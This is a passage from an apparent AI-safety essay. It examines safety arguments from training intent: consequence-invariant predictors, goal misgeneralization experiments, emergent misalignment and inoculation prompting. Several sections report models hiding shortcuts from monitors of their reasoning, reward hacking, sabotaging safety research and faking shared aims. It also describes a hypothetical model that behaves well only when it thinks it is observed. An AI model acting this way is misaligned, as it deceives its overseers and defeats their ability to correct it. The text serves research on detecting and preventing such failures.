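A predictor can be accurate and still steer events, because some predictions are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number z that goes up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives z any chance between 25% and 75% of going up, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could therefore push z towards 5 with perfectly accurate forecasts, by giving a 75% chance of going up whenever z is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

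Bengio and colleagues propose training the Predictor in a way that never favours one outcome over another. The objective, the updates and the choice of the final version must not depend on what happens when people use the answers, or on what anyone expects or wants to happen, a condition they call consequence-invariance. For example, developers may penalise a predictor for misjudging the chance of a flood, but they may not reward it because its forecast led people to prevent one.

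For the formal definition, let σ be a way of relabeling possible futures that leaves the past alone and changes no prior probability. Let σQ be the predictor that results from applying this relabeling to a predictor Q. The objective J is consequence-invariant if

J(σQ) = J(Q) for every such σ

and the training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to go from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

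In the example, swapping up and down is a relabeling of this kind. A predictor that is unchanged by the swap must lean upwards at −3 as strongly as it leans downwards at 3. It therefore can't steer towards 5, which would require leaning upwards at both points. It can still steer towards 0, because that behaviour looks the same after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, but they don't require this of every predictor during training, since a partly trained one will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

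### The bound on dangerous predictors

Partly trained predictors are therefore the main concern. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

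R_shell and C_bad are defined over bands of predictors with similar losses. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in each band, and the same limit holds for the average over all bands. If R_shell were one in a billion, a C_bad of 1,000 would give a bound of one in a million, but a C_bad of a billion would give a bound of 1, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1.

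The mathematics is simple once we assume that C_bad is finite, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They use consequence-invariance to explain why they expect C_bad to be small, but not in the proof itself. Training that never takes account of real-world effects does not directly favor predictors whose effects are harmful. Any concentration on dangerous predictors would have to come from a chance link between danger and something that training does respond to.

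They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

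Bengio and colleagues offer this only as a rough illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. But one flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes. For example, a predictor might always give the same estimate of harm, whatever message is proposed. The guardrail would then detect no difference between sending the message and withholding it, so it would let every message through. Networks with random weights can easily behave this way, especially if their outputs all start near the same value.

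Such a predictor would have a high loss, so training should move away from it. An appendix to the paper therefore gives a refined bound that weights each band by how often training leads there. But training might not remove a subtler flaw, such as a predictor being accurate about single messages but overlooking gradual influence over a long conversation, because this might hardly affect its average loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their estimate of rarity can fail badly if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, so they require the training objective to give real weight to questions about harm.

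Nobody can directly calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice. Developers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

### Assumptions and missing parts

The argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the prior or the data towards a harmful outcome, and that the Bayesian posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time isn't enough to establish the second assumption. If the system released 100 answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Harm is also measured by the posterior's own estimate, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count.

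Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers, including deliberate misuse, questions designed to defeat the system, scattered mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and harm from AI agents that other developers build around the Predictor. They also leave open whether several Predictors would be safe together.

Several parts of the design exist only as requirements. The paper doesn't give a finished program for telling facts from communication acts, or a complete training method. Bengio and colleagues believe it is possible to construct a consequence-invariant objective, but they say it's difficult to test for the property by observing a system's behaviour. They leave the exact relationship between the formal definition and the informal rule for later work. Developers can't obtain the guarantee by adjusting a current language model, because the design calls for a Predictor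 that doesn't start from one. In Sandia's terms, Bengio and colleagues have a safety theme and a proposed reason it would work, but no part to inspect.

The two arguments also lead to conflicting advice for developers. Buhl and colleagues rely on continuing to train the agent while it is in use, rewarding its latest answers. Bengio and colleagues forbid feeding the Predictor's released answers back into its current training, because this could teach it to influence events. They would allow later observations only as ordinary records in a new dataset for a new training run. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent coordinates its remaining errors, whereas Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated errors are rare. Each position makes sense within its own design, but engineers don't disagree in this way about whether heat melts solder. The disagreement seems a good reason to accept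 Google DeepMind's view that arguments about incentives can be part of a safety case without completing it.

### Whether the intended training took place

Both arguments are about the training that the designers planned, but the weights come from the training that ran, including any mistakes in the code. Google has reported a case in which the planned and actual training differed.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. Google tries not to use the monitors' findings in training, and thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes its stated policy: "We avoid training directly against our monitors." A model that loses reward for admitting a shortcut may keep taking the shortcut but stop admitting it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which this pressure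 arose by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives these figures for a small run that wasn't part of any model Google released. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

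Suppose the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Reasoning about incentives correctly predicts this result. A model penalised for what it writes about its shortcuts learns to write less about them, which is what Google's policy was meant to prevent. But making that prediction requires knowing what the penalty applied to, and a safety argument based on the written policy would have started from a false premise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had similar accidents.

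Faulty training tasks can have a related effect. If a task is impossible or its automatic grader is easy to fool, cheating may be the only way or the easiest way to earn the reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks in general. It did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

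An earlier experiment with a different model had the opposite result. Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A list of what training rewarded would not have let developers predict which result they would get. The Claude result is also a problem for the debate sketch, in which a grader examines everything the agent does.

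A safety argument about a nuclear weapon's design comes with checks that the factory built the parts as designed. The equivalent for a neural network would be to compare the code, data and rewards that developers actually used with the ones their safety argument describes. In some ways this is easier than inspecting hardware, because a computer can keep an exact record of what each grader received. If a fault showed the grader the model's reasoning in 1% of training episodes, an inspector who read the records of 300 randomly chosen episodes would have a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The inspector would still need the developers' intent to define what counts as a fault, in this case that the grader should not see the reasoning.

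However, a training fault is harder to fix than a fault in a weapon. A factory can replace a capacitor made of the wrong alloy. A training fault may have shifted every weight a little, so developers would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the fault or start again. The accident at Google also made inspection less reliable, because staff read a model's reasoning partly to find out whether training has gone wrong, and this fault trained the model to leave that evidence out.

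Training records may become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the work. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that a model used inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, for instance by corrupting the training code or the AI systems that grade those successors. They want developers to report reward hacking incidents as evidence about a model's motives. An inspector checking for this kind of tampering would need records that the models could not alter.

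## Goal misgeneralization as the counter-reply

In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training objective was correct. An inspector could read every training record and confirm that the code ran as planned, that nobody tampered with it, and that the reward matched what the developers wanted in every episode, and the network could still have learned to pursue something else.

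In misspecification, by contrast, the objective itself is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, notes that one system can have both problems. Goal misgeneralization also differs from plain incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good they are. Better predictions would normally mean fewer mistakes, but if the judgements are biased, better predictions help the system reach the wrong outcome.

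People discussed goal misgeneralization informally from at least 2016. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it from the pixels on the screen, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated 100,000 different training levels, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have worked. In all of them, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

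The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. But an agent that headed for the coin would have earned the same reward on every training level as one that headed for the right-hand end. To find out which the agent had learned to do, the researchers moved the coin to random places within its reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

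An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a failure rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Over so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but the researchers think it may come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind the agent.

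In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by making the coin invisible, and their own CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better than one that ignored the coin, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

"Get to the right-hand end" is only a guess about what the agent learned. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But their training method also uses a second output, the critic, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest when the agent stood beside the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. One correct reward therefore produced two different wrong targets in the same system.

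### A language model that asked for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model without using any rewards. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, with ten example dialogues. In each, the computer had to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and first asked the user for their values.

The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher handled one and three correctly, but with none it asked unnecessary questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8. It asked even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. The ten examples fitted "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering" equally well.

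This is weak evidence about training, because Gopher picked up the pattern from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights. But it shows that the ambiguity isn't limited to rewards or video games.

Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with a system's behaviour if the system performs the corresponding task well. They don't use "goal" to mean a desire or something represented inside the network. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. Gopher met this condition, since it could obviously add 6 and 2.

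Competent failures can be worse than incompetent ones. In another of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and did far worse than random movement would have, even though it could observe every penalty as it happened.

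### Two goals in two corridors

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the idea with definitions and a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but this part applies to training in general. U is the training objective, Ũ is a rival goal, and S is the set of conditions in which developers can train. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent is robustly capable on S if its policy is the best possible in every condition in S. The definitions, slightly simplified, are as follows.

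- Goal-environment ambiguity: the training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both have the same best policies in every condition in S.
- Substantial divergence: Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some condition in which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.
- Goal misgeneralization: the agent is robustly capable at U on S, but in new conditions it is robustly capable at some other goal and does very badly by U.

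By their lemma, if the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S, then the method may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes.

For example, an agent in the middle of a corridor can go left, go right or stay where it is. U gives 1 point for reaching a coin, and Ũ gives 1 point for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, but later somebody moves it to the left.

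| Condition and goal | Go left | Go right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, coin at right: U | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training, coin at right: Ũ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New, coin at left: U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New, coin at left: Ũ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two training rows are identical, so the environment is ambiguous between the goals. In the new corridor, going right is the best choice by Ũ but scores 0 by U when 1 was available, so the goals diverge. An agent that always goes right is perfect by U in training, so a method that may produce any perfect agent may produce this one. In the new corridor, it is still perfect by Ũ but scores 0 by U. Friedl and colleagues' proof has the same form. They take an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere and point out that it is also optimal for U throughout training.

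The definition leaves unclear when an agent is pursuing the wrong goal and when it is merely incompetent. Most people would call an agent incompetent if it went right in training and then froze when the coin moved, but one could always invent a goal that rewards freezing when the coin is on the left. Langosco and colleagues address this by testing whether pursuing a plausible goal explains an agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that began with random wandering. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

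The lemma also shows only that training may produce the wrong agent, not how likely that is. Its main assumption is that training may produce any capable agent, where Friedl and colleagues define "may" by what is possible "for all the developers know". That makes the lemma more relevant to safety arguments, which depend on what developers have reason to believe. But safety engineers don't need certainty. Sandia accepts a failure rate of one in a thousand for each subsystem, so a defender of the network would only have to give a good reason to think the wrong goal is sufficiently unlikely.

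### Where the argument from intent fails

Shah and colleagues borrow a distinction between the designers' wishes, the blueprint they use to build the system, and the system's behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the wishes and the blueprint, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour. In these terms, the argument from intent for the CoinRun agent would be as follows.

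1. The developers wanted the agent to get the coin.
2. The reward expressed this correctly.
3. Training produced an agent that reliably earned the reward on the training levels.

Conclusion: the weights make the agent go for the coin.

The conclusion was false even though all three premises were true. The intent existed, and a check of the reward function would have found no mistakes, but the inference from the intent to the weights was invalid. Good results in training were consistent with either goal, just as they were with either of the two rules that the runway network might have learned.

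A defender could object that the developers expressed only half of their intent, because they also chose the levels, and a dataset in which the coin never moves is a poor way to convey that the coin matters. The objection is fair for CoinRun, where a written completeness requirement would probably have caught the problem.

But every dataset keeps some features fixed, and most of them are less obvious than the position of a coin. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Hardly anyone in 2018 would have listed the absence of a pandemic as a property of the training data. The assistant might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever Alice preferred. It would then keep booking them during the pandemic, and might even try to talk her out of a video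 call.

### Adding distinguishing cases

The most direct reply is to train on distinguishing cases, in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different behaviour. In the example, adding one corridor with the coin at the left is enough to remove the ambiguity, because an agent that always goes right would then miss a coin during training.

Varying the coin's position during training worked well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end, and doing it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

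Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, making the region larger each time. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a proxy for the real goal until the region was quite large.

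*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few distinguishing cases may not be enough. Real training stops short of the best possible average score. If scores range from 0 to 1 and one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that may stop anywhere within 0.001 of the best average may therefore stop at this agent. If every level in real use is distinguishing, the same agent could lose more than 0.5 on average.

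Their first theorem generalizes this. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, β the same share in use, C the amount by which following the proxy can fall short in each distinguishing level, and ε the tolerance of training. If α ≤ ε, some agent that would pass training pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best score in use by more than βC.

### Training against the worst level

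Their remedy is to stop training for the average. They define an agent's regret in a level as the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own:

regret of policy π in level θ = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected score. In the corridor example, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the right and 1 when it is at the left. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The adversary will keep choosing corridors with the coin at the left, however rare they were to begin with, until the agent learns to go left in them.

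The second theorem is that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. A big advantage of this approach over fixing datasets by hand is that developers don't have to know what the rival goal is. They need only a correct reward and an adversary that searches well. With the X-rays, somebody had to notice the hospital's name before anyone could remove it.

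Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the rival goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and the rival goal was to collect more keys than it needed. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

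With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods solved the corner task at 1%, and some needed even fewer distinguishing levels. The most advanced version, in which the adversary edits levels as well as storing and replaying them, was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion of distinguishing levels tested, including one in 100,000.

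That last result depended on knowing the regret exactly, which was possible because the researchers had an algorithm that could solve each maze. Most real tasks have no such algorithm available, so the practical version estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current score in a level from the best score it has ever achieved there. This estimate can miss the agents it is meant to catch. If an agent has always ignored the coin in some level, its best and current scores are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is 1. In the key task, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

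The method also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless the adversary's edits could create them. The theorem covers only the levels the adversary can reach, and people decide which levels those are. An adversary limited to a simulator with one airport could never show the runway network a second airport.

The other assumption is that the reward stays correct in the distinguishing cases, but for some tasks those are the cases where it is wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labelled correctly. The system could learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These differ only for code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. If the developers added such code to the training data, the engineer would label it wrongly, and the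 labels would favour the wrong goal. Distinguishing cases help only when somebody knows the right answers or has a method, such as debate, for finding them.

Developers can also use an algorithm to generate several possible goals and then choose the one they meant. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, tested a proprietary algorithm for this on CoinRun. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person could then select the intended goal by choosing between two pictures. With that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it pursued the average of both goals without a human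 choice.

Here the developers' intent does affect the result after the original training, and this takes only one answer. But the algorithm still needed levels in which the coin had moved, so somebody had to suspect that the coin's position mattered or happen to collect varied levels. The final agent also missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

### Whether training favours the intended goal

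Friedl and colleagues' lemma treats training as having no bias among agents that do equally well, but real training methods have an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A defender can hope that this bias favours the intended goal, which would then be the likely result even from ambiguous data.

Some bias of this kind is essential, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant learns to book flights by studying two of Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score of

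c × cost + s × stops + n × night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, so she dislikes all three. Both times, however, she took a non-stop night flight because every alternative had a stop. Her choices tell the assistant only that

s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c

The weights c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2 also satisfy these conditions, and an assistant that learned them would look for expensive night flights.

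We can calculate how common this kind of mistake is. If s is fixed at −5 and c and n can each take any value from −5 to 5, the possible combinations form a square with an area of 100. The combinations that fit Alice's choices cover an area of about 52.8, and c is positive in 37.5 of that. So about 71% of the combinations that explain her behaviour perfectly also make the assistant prefer higher prices. A method that chose evenly among them would probably get her wishes wrong. A programmer who knew that people rarely want to pay more could prevent this error by ruling out positive values of c. The programmer's intent would then directly affect the weights, but only because there are three of them and each has a known meaning. Nobody knows how to do this with the billions of weights in a large network.

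The experiments with neural networks give the defender mixed support. The CoinRun agents consistently learned the wrong goal in several training runs from different random starting points. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn in general, because they involve simpler features or give more frequent feedback. For instance, they rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

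Sometimes the bias resolves an ambiguity that the developers never considered. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. That would be the wrong choice if the developers cared about lines, but nothing in the training distinguished colour from shape.

Inductive bias can help too. When Shah and colleagues placed coins only in the last fifth of the level, "search the last fifth" would have fitted the training data perfectly, but the agent learned to find coins everywhere. A little variation seems to have made the intended goal easier to learn than the alternative. Nobody had a theory that predicted how much variation this would take, and the maze with the cheese needed a lot more. For a safety argument, developers would need either such a theory or measurements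 on the kind of network they plan to use.

### How much the game agents show about language models

The CoinRun agent learned from only one game. A large language model is trained on a huge amount of text about what people want, including that players collect coins, so it might learn the intended goal much more easily. Shah and colleagues note that larger models and more training data often make networks more robust. If that applies to goals as well as skills, small game agents are a poor guide to current systems.

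The direct evidence from language models is thin. Besides Gopher, Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice, in which case the objective was misspecified. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such requests were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

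Later research has not closed this gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked with mazes in 2025, and Friedl and colleagues proved theorems in 2026 without running experiments. Anthropic's experiment with faulty tasks and Owain Evans's experiment with insecure code did use language models, but the training signals in both were bad from the start, so neither is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.

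The existing examples also don't show how often goal misgeneralization happens. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to produce it, although the agent that followed the wrong bot came from an existing project. They suggest measuring the rate by varying features that stayed fixed during training, one at a time, and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. If developers tried 59 such features, chosen at random, and none caused a problem, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the fixed features would (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). But choosing at random is hard, because nobody has a complete list of the fixed features.

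One rival goal would be especially hard to find this way. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues its own goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. It would behave as intended whenever it thought they were watching. Its behavior would differ from what was intended only when it thought they were not, so developers could include such cases in training only by building tests that the model mistakes for real use.

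## Whether the purpose behind the data reaches the model

Nobody could have told the CoinRun agent what the coin was for, because it took in only pixels and rewards. A language model takes in text, so developers can state the purpose of the training in the data. They can also train two copies of a model to give the same outputs, state a different purpose to each, and see whether the copies turn out differently. This experiment was not possible with earlier learned components.

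### Insecure code with and without a reason

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in early 2025, Jan Betley and others in Owain Evans's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. This means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put the original rate at 20% of the model's answers, rising to 65% when the questions evoked programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an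 open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley's group also built a control dataset with the same insecure answers, but in which the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security course. A model trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. Only the requests differed between the two datasets, so they must have caused the difference in the models' behavior.

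The group's explanation is that an assistant who helps a teacher doesn't need bad intentions to write insecure code. Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter, if we loosely treat training as inference about what kind of assistant would give such answers. Suppose that when nobody asks for insecure code, a malicious assistant writes it 90% of the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. Each unrequested example then multiplies the odds of malice by 90. Suppose also that both write it 90% of the time when a teacher asks for it. Each requested example then multiplies the odds by 1, so even 6,000 of them leave the odds unchanged.

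The purpose stated in the control data was fictitious, since there was no course and there were no students. The researchers' real aim was the same for both datasets: to find out what the training would do. A developer's intent can therefore affect the model in this way only if it appears in the training text, and a false statement of intent may work as well as a true one.

The control was also less successful than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, training seven models that differed only in their random seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers added a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note that the answer would not intentionally contain errors, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained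 on secure code stayed close to zero with either wording. The stated purpose seems to have confined most of the misalignment to conversations that resembled the training data, without removing it. GPT-4o did not clearly show this pattern, with a rate of only 0.3% under the teaching prompt.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups of researchers turned this observation into a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

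In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model learned to answer in capitals but stayed in English. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data. Emergent misalignment fell almost to zero, although the model still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from a dataset of reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits flaws in how its work is graded. A dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also produced some misalignment, and the sentence reduced that too.

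Tan and colleagues tested whether any fixed sentence could work by acting as a label, so that the model learns to behave badly when the label is present and normally when it is absent. Their placebo, a sentence about writing code for users that closely resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention errors, did not prevent the misalignment. In another test, they taught a smaller model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The meaning of the words therefore matters, including meaning that the model has only recently learned. However, the effect was weaker with Alice, whom the model had learned to associate with capital letters.

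Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four kinds of flawed training data, one of which closely resembles the coin problem. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or lower. The model could therefore do well by looking for mentions of ambience instead of judging the review. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the flawed data.

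This is a new way for intent to influence the weights. The model relied less on the shortcut even though the developers added no distinguishing cases and changed no labels. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of the shortcut worked much less well, so the developers still had to know what the shortcut was.

The method is also sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on maths conversations in which the user was always right, and it learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, used a rebuilt version of this task and found that the method rarely made the model correct the user's mistake.

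The instructions don't state what the developers want, since nobody at these laboratories wanted a malicious, evil assistant. The original theory was that an honest description of what training rewards would stop the model from learning to disobey. A researcher on the Wichers project, commenting under the online post *Inoculation prompting*, now thinks this is wrong. The researcher thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour. If so, inoculation prompting shows that developers can use words to steer what a model learns, but they choose those words for their effect and not to tell the model their purpose.

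### Reward hacking in production training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for training like that used for the company's Claude models. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks that could be passed that way. It also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misalignment on other tests was 75–90% lower, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude.

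One sentence about what cheating meant reduced the misalignment more than the usual remedy, extensive further training on good behaviour in conversations. That training removed the misalignment only on tests that resembled conversations. When the model worked as an agent, up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests.

This experiment is less well controlled than the one with the teaching requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and an instruction that permits cheating can change what it tries and how soon it finds a trick. The two versions of the model therefore had the same reward function but trained on different outputs. That difference may matter. When the Anthropic researchers took existing answers, added the permission afterwards and trained a model on the result, misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*,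 points out that general permission works in reinforcement learning, whereas training on fixed examples needs an instruction that describes the particular misbehaviour. Developers can't write such an instruction unless they know how the model will cheat.

Outside researchers have had mixed results in repeating the study. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models reliably learned to cheat but became only slightly and inconsistently misaligned. An instruction that asked for cheating gave the highest average rate of misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of the results that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to draw a conclusion. By contrast, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment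 Pretraining* reports that strong instructions reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models with 6.9 billion weights each.

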